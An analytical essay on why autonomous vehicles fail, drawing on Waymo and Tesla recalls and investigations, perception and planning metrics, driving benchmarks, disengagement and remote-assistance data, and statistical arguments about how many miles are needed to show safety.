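Waymo filed another recall on the same day, after a collision, over how its cars behave at intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed.

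The car had detected the officer and interpreted the signal, a task that engineers at both Waymo and Mobileye use as an example of a hard problem. It then failed at something that looks easier, which was to retain the order to stop after a van blocked its view of the officer. The order was still in force, so the car's description of the scene had to keep it. Either a better view or a longer memory would have prevented this collision, but no set of sensors on the car can see past every van.

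The fleet had handled the basic situation before. In a November 2024 crash report, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, a Waymo in San Francisco stopped for a traffic officer in the crosswalk and remained stopped when the light turned green. The reported collision involved a pickup truck that had pulled up behind it. One case is little evidence of how often the software failed, but it shows that the recall concerned a gap in an ability the software already had.

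### When the car could not see

The best evidence for Waymo's view that sensing still limits self-driving comes from its competitor, Tesla. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system, after four crashes in which a car had entered an area of poor visibility caused by sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, in Arizona in 2023, the Tesla killed a pedestrian.

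In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that normally comes before it can ask for a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency's summary concerns the part of the system that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is degraded. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the system did not detect the loss of visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact.

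In these crashes, the cameras delivered a poor image and the software did not detect that it was poor. Radar or lidar might have made up for the poor image, at least in glare. If the software had detected the problem, it could have slowed the car down with the sensors it had, as the simulated expert in the LEAD experiments did at night and in heavy rain. The human supervisors did not prevent the crashes either, and glare dazzles people too. The investigation supports the case for more kinds of sensor but does not show that they are the only solution.

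Tesla's problems go beyond what its cameras miss. In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation into the same system, over cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes.

Hidden pedestrians limit sensing in a different way, because the car's sensors may have no line of sight to them. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. Waymo says its software detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's model estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

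If that account is right, the perception system could have done little more after the child appeared. NHTSA is asking whether the car was appropriately cautious before then, given the nearby school, the crossing guard on duty, the other children and several double-parked cars. That is a question about planning, and a small difference in speed can determine whether the car hits someone. Suppose a car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If it is travelling at 17 mph and hits somebody at 6 mph, the person came into view about 5.4 metres ahead. From 15 mph, the same car would have stopped after 4.8 metres, before reaching the person.

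Forecasting could also have helped, but the software would have had to estimate the chance that somebody would run out from behind one of those SUVs at that hour, not predict a particular child's path. Better sensing may have helped too, as it did with the pedestrian behind the city bus, but nobody has published whether sensors could have detected any part of the child under or around the SUV.

### What the documents leave out

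Recall reports are short, and the company at fault writes them. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its school-bus and construction-zone reports, and put what explanation it gave in other fields. Companies also black out parts of their NHTSA crash reports that they claim are confidential, including the street names in the San Francisco case. Cruise's first reports on the October 2023 collision did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over those reports.

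A report that names one cause may also obscure others. For the Tempe crash, an investigator could equally point to the lost tracking history, the missing category for people crossing outside a crosswalk, the suppressed braking or the driver's phone, because changing any one of them might have prevented the death. Waymo's repeated recalls are useful evidence of this problem, because construction-zone failures happened again in the autumn after the company had addressed some faults in June. Waymo may have fixed those faults badly, or the cars may have had others that nobody had yet identified.

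Which category an error belongs to also depends partly on how we define the categories. Suppose a car located every cone to within a few centimetres but still drove between two of them into a closed lane. If perception means finding objects, this was a decision error. If perception means describing what is around the car now, the description should have included the lane closure, and the error was one of perception. If the description had no way to represent a closed lane, the fault was in the scene representation. Whichever category applies, the sensors located the cones accurately, and adding more sensors would not have helped.

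The mix of failures in these cases also depends on which cars they come from. Uber, Cruise and Waymo all used cameras, lidar and radar together, which may be why their sensors usually did register the object. The Tesla cases come from cars that drive by camera and have a person at the wheel. A fleet's recalls therefore show the failures that its particular equipment did not prevent, not how often each kind of failure occurs per mile. In the last column of the table, the action is judged against what the software had worked out at the time.

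| Case | Sensors registered it? | Described correctly? | Motion forecast correctly? | Action right, given the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes, 5.6 seconds ahead | No, the label kept changing | No | No, braking held back |
| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | Yes, though the rear section hid the front | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian, 2023 | Partly, her legs | No, classed as a side collision | Does not apply | Arguably |
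| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Yes | Unclear, the link to the tow truck may have been missing | No | Yes |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Yes | No, damage score too low | Does not apply | Yes |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | Yes | No, wrong intentions | No, wrong priorities |
| Waymo, school bus, January 2026 | Yes | No, remote assistant answered wrongly | Does not apply | Yes |
| Waymo, flooded lanes, 2026 | Yes | Mostly, depth uncertain | Does not apply | No |
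| Waymo, Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | Unclear | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| Waymo, Bay Area lane closures, May 2026 | Unclear | No "and/or" yes | Unclear | Yes "and/or" no |
| Waymo, closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Waymo, police roadblock, 2026 | Yes | Probably not, its meaning was missing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Waymo, officer's hand signal, 2026 | Yes, until something blocked the view | At first | Does not apply | Unclear |
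| Tesla, glare, fog and dust | Poorly | No, poor visibility undetected | Unclear | Unclear |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, 2026 | Only once the child emerged | Yes, by Waymo's account | Unclear | Under investigation |

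## Which test scores track the ability to drive

Engineers need to know within days whether a change to a network makes the car drive better. Recalls come too late for that, so engineers usually rely on test scores. The most common perception scores measure how well the software finds objects. If perception is no longer the hard part of driving, those scores could keep rising without the car driving any better.

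### Scores for detecting objects

The standard score is average precision. A detector attaches a confidence to each object it reports, and engineers choose how much confidence to require. At each setting, precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reported. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

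$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr.$$

Researchers usually average this over classes such as cars and pedestrians, as *PAVE* (2025) does for a dataset of production self-driving cars.

Suppose ten cars surround the self-driving car, and the detector finds nine with no false alarms. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 after that, so average precision is 0.9. The score is the same whether the missed car is braking hard just ahead or parked 50 metres behind, because the formula does not account for where an object is or what it is doing.

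The nuScenes detection score is named after a widely used set of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. Half of it is average precision, and the other half depends on errors in the position, heading and other properties of the objects the detector found. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, tested whether the score reflects which objects matter. They deleted five vehicles from each scene, comparing nearby vehicles with distant ones and fast vehicles with slow ones. The score was about the same whichever vehicles they deleted.

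Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, measured how errors in object detection affect driving. They added one kind of error at a time to the true objects in nuPlan and let a planner drive on the result.

| Error added to the true objects | Average precision | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92.8 |
| Detections arrive half a second late | 100 | 89.8 |
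| Headings wrong by 7.5 degrees | 100 | 85.4 |
| Headings wrong by 45 degrees | 100 | 65.4 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too near | 83.2 | 93.5 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 83.3 | 85.8 |

Average precision stayed at 100 in the heading tests because the usual matching rule compares only the centres of the true and detected objects. The last two rows have practically equal precision, but the car drove slightly better than normal when the detections placed objects closer than they were, and clearly worse when they placed objects farther away.

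An error of 45 degrees on every object is extreme, but an error of 7.5 degrees already lowered the driving score by seven points. These are all perception errors, so when average precision fails to track driving, it may be leaving out perception errors that affect driving. The mismatch alone does not show that perception is solved or that planning is the bottleneck.

### Weighing errors by their effect on the plan

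Philion and colleagues proposed using a planner to decide which errors matter. They trained a small network on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. Given a map and the objects of the past two seconds, it produces a heat map of where the car is likely to be at each moment of the next four seconds. They run it once on the true objects $o^*$ and once on the detector's objects $A(s)$, and add up the differences between the heat maps:

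$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s))\big).$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position $\Delta$ seconds from now. A perfect detector scores zero. Missing a distant parked car barely changes the heat maps, while missing a fast vehicle nearby changes them a lot. The leading detector of the time scored worst when it detected a phantom object in front of the car that made the truck ahead seem to be reversing. The planner then predicted that the car would stop.

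To check the planner-based measure against human judgement, Philion and colleagues chose 75 scenes in which it and the nuScenes score differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Online raters agreed with the planner-based measure in 79 per cent of 730 answers, though some of their comments suggested they had not fully understood the task.

A large change of plan is not always harmful, however, and a small one can be fatal. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give the example of a car that makes a long detour around a traffic cone that isn't there, and another that swerves only slightly because of a perception error but hits a real cone. They therefore looked at how the planner compares its options. Let $a^*$ be the best action given the true scene and $a$ any alternative. If $EU_p$ is the expected value of an action given the true scene and $EU_q$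 its expected value given the perceived scene, the damage done by the error is

$$\min_a \Big( \big[EU_q(a^*) - EU_q(a)\big] - \big[EU_p(a^*) - EU_p(a)\big] \Big).$$

In one example, a car can drive on or brake hard. Hitting a cone scores −10 and hard braking scores −5. The cone is at the side of the road, so driving on scores 0, which is 5 more than braking. If perception places the cone in the car's path, driving on appears to score −10, which is 5 less than braking. The error lowers the difference by 10 and reverses the decision. An equal error in the cone's position would not affect the decision if the cone stayed outside the car's path.

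This method also shows that the closest missed detections are not always the worst. Li and Yang hid a stationary obstacle from a car travelling at 14 metres per second that would brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Missing the obstacle was worst at 30 metres, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it.

Li and Yang also ran the most direct test of whether detection scores can rise without better driving. They trained a detector for 15 passes through the data and scored it after each pass. The nuScenes score tended to rise until the end, but neither planner-based measure improved significantly after the seventh pass. Results on a third measure, which gives more weight to nearby objects, suggested that distant and difficult objects had dominated the later training. This supports the hypothesis for one detector, but Li and Yang did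 not use the 15 versions to drive. They also warn that planner-based scores depend on the planner, so scores from different planners are not comparable. Errors that would make a good planner drive worse might not affect a bad one.

### Crashes caused by errors that look harmless

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for perception errors that make the car crash but leave the detection score high. They tuned two planners in the CARLA simulator until neither crashed in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario. The search started with a crash caused by hiding another vehicle completely. It then restored the detections piece by piece and added small position and heading errors, keeping only changes that raised the score and still ended in a crash.

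In one study, a planner crashed at a left turn across oncoming traffic after a single missed detection out of 390, combined with position errors averaging 6 centimetres and heading errors of about two degrees. The nuScenes score for that drive was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the errors the study found scored above the 99th percentile of the detector's scores on real recordings.

Such errors seem to be isolated. When Sadeghi and colleagues changed them at random by small amounts, the share of crashes fell quickly while the perception score stayed high. Nobody knows how often these errors occur on real roads, and Sadeghi and colleagues say they cannot compute the probability. The experiment shows that a high detection score cannot guarantee safety, but not that such crashes are common. It also shows a weakness in the planners, since leaving more room would have prevented crashes caused by errors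 of a few centimetres.

### Newer safety-weighted scores

Tanaka and colleagues proposed a version of average precision that counts an object as found only if the detector places its nearest surface no more than half a metre too far away. For nearby objects, this measure was 76.6 when the detector placed them too near and 24.7 when it placed them too far, in line with the driving scores. For objects beyond 20 metres, the measure also fell to 25.0 when the detector placed them too far, although the driving score was still 92.5, so it exaggerated the danger of distant errors.

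Their second measure compares each detection with the object's position when the computation finishes. On this measure, a detector that combined cameras and lidar scored lower than one that used lidar alone (49.2 against 53.6), although its ordinary average precision was higher (68.4 against 64.3). The extra computing time outweighed the gain in accuracy. Faster hardware and software shorten this delay, so the result does not contradict Waymo's case for using several kinds of sensor.

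Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, avoid choosing a planner by calculating how hard the car would have to brake because of each error. For a phantom object at distance $R$ the required braking is

$$a = \frac{(v - v_o)^2}{2\,\big(R - (v - v_o)\,t\big)},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_o$ the phantom's speed and $t$ the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car doing 14 metres per second with a stationary phantom 40 metres ahead would need to brake at about 2.7 metres per second squared. Multiplying the average braking by how long the phantom persists gives the speed lost for no reason. In one recorded case, a phantom lasted 19 seconds and never called for more than 1.6 metres per second squared, but the total came to 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h.

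Kaul and colleagues' method can change how detectors compare. On nuScenes, one detector produced about 40,200 phantom cars and another about 36,200, but the second detector's phantoms lasted longer and added up to 50 per cent more lost speed. Depending on the detector, dataset and measure, 65 to 93 per cent of all errors fell below the level that Kaul and colleagues consider critical. The method ignores lanes, however, so it rates many missed cars on the other side of the road as dangerous. About 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were not in the self-driving car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend it for finding cases to examine, not for certifying safety. *EPSM* (2025) describes a score that covers both object and lane detection, and that identified critical errors conventional scores missed.

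### Distance from the human path

Researchers have traditionally scored predictions and plans by how far they lie from what people really did. If $y_t$ is the proposed position at moment $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ the recorded one, the average displacement error and the final displacement error are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert y_t - \hat{y}_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert y_T - \hat{y}_T \rVert.$$

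Suppose a human driver travels at 5 metres per second and passes a parked van with 0.8 metres to spare. Two planners each propose a position for each of the next four seconds. Planner A matches the driver exactly except at the third second, when the car is alongside the van and 0.9 metres closer to it than the driver was. Its errors are 0, 0, 0.9 and 0 metres, averaging 0.225 metres, with a final error of zero, but the car scrapes the van. Planner B follows the driver's line at 4 metres per second. Its errors are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, averaging 2.5 metres, with a final error of 4 metres. Planner B passes the van safely, although its average error is about eleven times Planner A's.

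A predictor of other road users' behavior usually offers several futures, and the common score counts only the one closest to what happened. A predictor can therefore score well with one accurate future and five absurd ones, though a planner that accounts for all six may brake for no reason. Baniodeh and colleagues report both this score and one that weights each future by its probability. Ivanovic and Pavone (2022) measured how sensitive the planner's costs are to each road user, to find which prediction errors matter for driving. Li and Yang, who review this work, object that the method captures only the effect of small changes.

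Displacement error is a poor guide to driving ability. In 2018 Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found that two driving networks with the same prediction error could differ greatly in how well they drove. Daniel Dauner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on nuPlan in 2023. The planner that ranked first in that year's open-loop contest did poorly in closed loop, where a simple rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, beat the learned ones.

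In 2023 and 2024, researchers showed that a small network could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's own motion as input, with no cameras or information about other road users. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) attributes such results partly to imbalance in the dataset. If most recordings show a car continuing its current motion, a planner that always does the same will have a small error.

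In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Bosch repeated the comparison with newer systems. They collected the displacement error and Bench2Drive score of seven systems. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest Driving Score. Hydra-NeXt, which drove best, had an error of 0.92 metres. The researchers report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving, but the seven pairs in their table give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

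### When Waymo scaled one design

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found that displacement errors and closed-loop failures fell together as they trained larger models of a single design on more data. They argue that earlier studies may have missed this connection because they compared systems that differed in architecture, size and training objective all at once. If they are right, displacement error is useful for judging whether a bigger version of the same model will drive better, but unreliable for choosing between designs.

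Two features of the study made agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results more likely. First, apart from collisions, a closed-loop run counted as a failure when the car's progress differed greatly from the human driver's, so these failures measured distance from the human driver, as displacement error does. Second, the researchers adjusted each model's preference for progress until all the models were about equally assertive. This was a fair way to isolate the effect of scale, but it largely removed differences in assertiveness, which are one of the main reasons rankings change between open and closed loop, as the comparison of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive suggests.

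Wang and colleagues cite the Waymo study as showing that the relationship does not hold across architectures. Waymo tested only one family of models, so its results are not evidence for or against that claim.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

The open-loop benchmarks have changed in response to this criticism. NAVSIM still asks for a single four-second path on a recorded scene, but its score no longer depends on distance from the human path. The formula is

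$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12},$$

where $NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, $DAC$ is 1 if it stays on the drivable area, $TTC$ stands for keeping a safe time to collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress along the route. In the example with the van, Planner A gets zero because $NC$ is zero. If Planner B's lower speed earns it 0.8 for progress and it gets full marks for everything else, it scores 11/12, or 92 out of 100. The second version of NAVSIM adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and also restarts the car from disturbed positions to test whether it recovers.

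Bench2Drive tests a car on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7.

Wang and colleagues found eight systems with results on both benchmarks. The NAVSIM score tracked the Driving Score much better than displacement error had, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Among the components of the NAVSIM score, progress best predicted the Driving Score (0.83). Collision avoidance was a weaker predictor (0.45), partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. The product of $NC$, $DAC$ and $EP$ tracked the Driving Score as well as the full formula did.

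The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which had the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. It came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, where it scored 66.8 against 89.2 for the winner, SparseDriveV2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which they say Bench2Drive penalizes, but they also say that the Driving Score in these figures excludes slow driving, which is reported separately. SafeDrive may instead have got stuck more often, or the difference may partly be noise, since scores for the same model vary by about five points between runs. Eight systems are also a small sample, and they differ in sensors and network size.

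Other tests fill some of the remaining gaps. InterPlan uses harder scenes than Val14. Waymo's end-to-end dataset concentrates on rare situations and has human raters score several possible paths for each one, so a system does not lose points for choosing a good path that differs from the recorded driver's. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) directly tests whether a planner reacts to what is in front of it by inserting a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into 3,228 NAVSIM scenes and comparing the planned path before and after.

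| Benchmark | What it adds | A strong recent result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | Real scenes, scored on safety and progress over four seconds | 93.5 (DriveSuprim) | Human drivers: 94.8 |
| Bench2Drive | Closed loop from sensor input, with traffic that reacts | 95.2 (TFv6) | Rule-based expert with full information: 97.0 |
| nuPlan Val14 | Closed loop on recorded roads, true objects given | 94.2 (TerraZero) | Replay of the human path: 82.1 |
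| nuPlan interPlan | 80 difficult scenes of the same kind | 70.9 (TerraZero) | Best earlier planner: 63.7 |

Top scores on three of the four benchmarks are close to the ceiling, or at least to the best available reference. The leading systems now score close to human drivers on NAVSIM, but planning four seconds ahead doesn't show that they drive as well as people. interPlan leaves the most room for improvement, but it has only 80 scenes, and they are known in advance.

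### Flaws in the benchmarks

A closed-loop test can also mislead. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) examined how Bench2Drive turns a planned path into steering. The default controller steers towards the system's own path, but switches to a point on the prescribed route whenever the angle towards that point is smaller or the car is far off its path. In some scenarios this replaced the system's own steering in more than half of all frames. The switch can correct a drifting car, but it can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

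On a ten-route subset, UniAD's Driving Score fell from 53.4 to 19.8 when the researchers switched this off, and it no longer completed any route without an infraction. VAD's score did not change. A dummy driver that ignored all sensors, kept to 18 km/h and steered towards the route scored 48.6, within five points of both systems under the default settings. So a score of about 50 on these routes is almost no evidence of whether a system can perceive or plan.

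The route point was another problem. In training it lay about five metres ahead of the car, but in the test it was roughly ten times as far away and jumped forward in steps of tens of metres. Supplying it as in training raised UniAD to 26.1 and VAD from 52.5 to 59.3. VAD's gain of nearly seven points is larger than the four or five it got from perfect perception in *Bench2Drive-Plan*, though the routes were different and the scores are noisy. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also noticed that UniAD handled perception and prediction well but its planning component made little use of the results, which they offer as a possible explanation for its low score. If this is right, better detection would hardly help UniAD.

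Bench2Drive's separate comfort score divided each drive into one-second pieces and measured the share that were smooth, so every second a car spent stuck counted as smooth. Across eight systems, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary. Scoring comfort per metre driven and correcting several errors in the code reduced the correlation to 0.06.

The benchmark's training data have errors too. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that parked cars have no labels in most of the CARLA towns, so a network can learn to treat parked and moving cars differently for the wrong reason. The simulator also waits for the system to finish computing before it advances, according to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, so the benchmark doesn't penalize slow systems for their delay, although on a real road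 oncoming cars keep moving while the system computes.

Tests built on real recordings have the opposite problem with traffic, because the other cars often follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. Most of the collisions that Gigaflow's developers reviewed in Waymax came from this behaviour or from impossible starting positions. *AETHER* (2026) ran four planners in the same scenes with both replayed and reactive traffic. With replay, 39 to 47 per cent of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded car drove into the back of a tested car that had slowed down or left its recorded path. Reactive traffic cut collisions of this kind from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs. Collisions that were the planner's fault did not change significantly (113 with replay and 139 with reactive traffic), and the four planners ranked in the same order.

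Replay therefore makes every planner look more dangerous than it is, but may still show which is better. The choice of reactive traffic also affects the results. When *AETHER* substituted a few cars that follow a simple distance-keeping rule, about half of the runs ended differently and the scores rose.

Nobody has established that the simulated cars that react to the tested car behave like real drivers. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) points out that most tests of simulated traffic check only whether the whole scene stays close to the recording. They do not check how the other cars respond when the tested car leaves its recorded path, as it will under any new planner.

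## What crash and intervention statistics show

Road statistics avoid the main weakness of simulators because the other drivers are real people. These statistics provide evidence about which kind of error causes most of the harm and how fast self-driving cars are improving. The figures on causes are weaker because crashes are much easier to count than to explain.

### What goes wrong when people drive

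The best-known breakdown of crash causes concerns human drivers and comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorted the driver errors behind a national sample of more than 5,000 crashes into five types.

| Type of error | Examples | Share of crashes |
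|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other type of error | Distraction, blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, following too closely, illegal manoeuvres | 41% |
| Execution | Overcorrecting, a poor evasive manoeuvre | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's speed | 17% |

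The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one crash can involve several errors. Mueller and colleagues assumed that self-driving cars would prevent the crashes in the first two rows, which make up 33 per cent. That is the source of the widely quoted finding that such cars might avoid only about a third of crashes.

The arithmetic is right, but the estimate is too low in one respect, because the 23 per cent leaves out crashes in which a driver was speeding and also noticed a pedestrian too late. A car that noticed the pedestrian earlier might have stopped even at that speed. The estimate is too high in another respect, because preventing the whole third would take perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction, as IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) concedes.

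The other two-thirds of crashes would remain only if designers let cars take the same risks as people. PAVE, an industry coalition, objected to this assumption in its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020). It said that companies can program cars never to speed or break traffic law, and that those behaviours accounted for another 38 per cent of crashes, which would bring the preventable share to 72 per cent. PAVE also said that no developer had even hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed, according to Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The 72 per cent is an upper limit, because a speeding driver may also have misjudged a gap, and PAVE's sum counts a crash twice if the driver was both speeding and drunk.

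The two sides disagree about what companies will choose to build, and neither figure measures how difficult planning is for a machine. Most of the human "planning" errors in the sample were speeding and illegal manoeuvres, which people commit knowingly and a simple rule can prevent. Working out that a row of cones closes a lane is a hard planning problem for a car, but sober human drivers rarely get it wrong, so it would hardly appear in these files. The study therefore gives little support to the view that planning is the bottleneck, although its categories nearly match those in the debate. The 17 per cent for prediction is more relevant, because no simple rule prevents a misjudged gap.

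### Disengagements

California has the oldest public record of failures by self-driving cars under test. Companies with a testing permit there must report their mileage and disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving or the test driver takes over. California DMV (2026) counted more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025.

Miles driven per disengagement looks like a measure of progress. Waymo's figure rose from 5,600 to 11,000 in a year, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). In the year to November 2020, Waymo's figure was 29,945 and Cruise's was 28,520, according to Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). Despite these similar figures, Cruise's driverless service had ended three years later, while Waymo went on to expand into more cities.

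Robohub called disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams report different things. A company can also improve its figure by testing on easier roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in. By 2020 the leading companies were questioning the value of the data, according to Claims Journal (2020).

A fall in miles per disengagement is just as hard to interpret. The figure for Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, took this as a bad sign. The software may have become worse, but Nuro may equally have moved to harder streets or started testing a less mature version.

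The measure also covers a smaller share of a company's driving as the company matures. Waymo reported 3.3 million test miles in California for 2025. By February 2026 its cars were driving more than that every week without a human driver, across all its cities.

Companies also state a cause for each disengagement, but these labels are not reliable enough to show whether perception or planning fails more often. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car has begun a left turn in front of an oncoming van. The driver knows what the car did, but not whether the software missed the van, expected it to slow down or accepted too small a gap. Someone has to work that out afterwards from the logs, as in Ng's procedure of correcting one part at a time, and an outsider cannot tell whether anyone did. For the same failure, one company may write "planning", another "prediction" and a third that the driver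 felt uncomfortable, so a tally of causes would partly measure differences in reporting. Because the driver braked, it is also unknown whether the turn would have ended in a crash.

### When driverless cars ask for help

A driverless car has no test driver, so the nearest equivalent of a disengagement is a request to remote staff. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often their cars make such requests. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

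Their replies do give some idea of what the cars need help with. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, gave the example of an unusual road closure. Zoox's staff may assess a scene or suggest a path. May Mobility's cars request approval before doing something outside their normal range of behaviour. Waymo's letter lists tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way round an obstacle. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can also drive a stuck car themselves at up to 10 mph.

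Apart from the housekeeping, these requests are mostly about what a scene means or what to do about it, not about detecting an object. This fits the view that sensing is no longer the main difficulty, but the companies chose the examples, and a car sends a request only when its software registers uncertainty. The requests therefore leave out cases where a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one with high confidence. Remote staff also cannot help with sudden dangers. Waymo says an answer takes seconds and that the requests are not meant for avoiding collisions.

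Staffing figures don't show how often cars request help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That comes to 11,760 hours of work a week, during which the fleet drives about 4 million miles. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents worked without pause, they could answer one request for every three miles driven. If they were busy one per cent of the time, they would answer one for every 280 miles.

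Waymo says requests per mile have fallen materially and the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. If so, a raw count would overstate how much the cars depend on people. The useful figure would be the share of requests in which the answer changed what the car did, which Waymo also withheld as a trade secret.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Deaths are the most serious outcome, but they are so rare that it takes an enormous distance to measure them. If a fleet causes deaths at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance that it drives $m$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, the fleet has to drive far enough that a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance at that rate:

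$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{2.996}{\lambda}.$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went into service.

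The distance grows if anybody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, 578 million. It grows far more if the aim is to show that the car is somewhat better than people. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20 per cent below the human one. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause $\mu$ deaths, the fleet would cause $0.8\mu$, give or take about $\sqrt{0.8\mu}$ by chance. To distinguish the two rates with 95 per cent confidence, the gap has to be about 1.645 times that chance variation:

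$$0.2\,\mu = 1.645\sqrt{0.8\,\mu} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu \approx 54,$$

and human drivers cover about 5 billion miles for every 54 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes the same figure to Kalra and Paddock's employer, the RAND Corporation, and lists 30 billion miles for Mobileye's much stricter standard. It objects that such estimates use the bell curve, which is inaccurate when the number of crashes is low. The objection matters most for a fleet with no deaths or only a few, and much less for one with several dozen.

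Injury rates are easier to measure than death rates. The American rate in 2013 was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and under 4 million driverless miles without an injury would be enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. The useful comparisons between driverless cars and people therefore use injuries and airbag deployments.

The calculation treats the fleet as a single driver that never changes. Companies replace their software many times over such a distance, so a clean record partly reflects versions no longer on the road.

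### Waymo's record

Waymo had counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, less than a week's driving short of 275 million. This does not meet the formula's standard of proof, which requires a count of deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable comparison. It counts fatal crashes under "serious injury or worse", a category in which it reports 95 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three against 58. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which anyone reported an injury, and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag opened.

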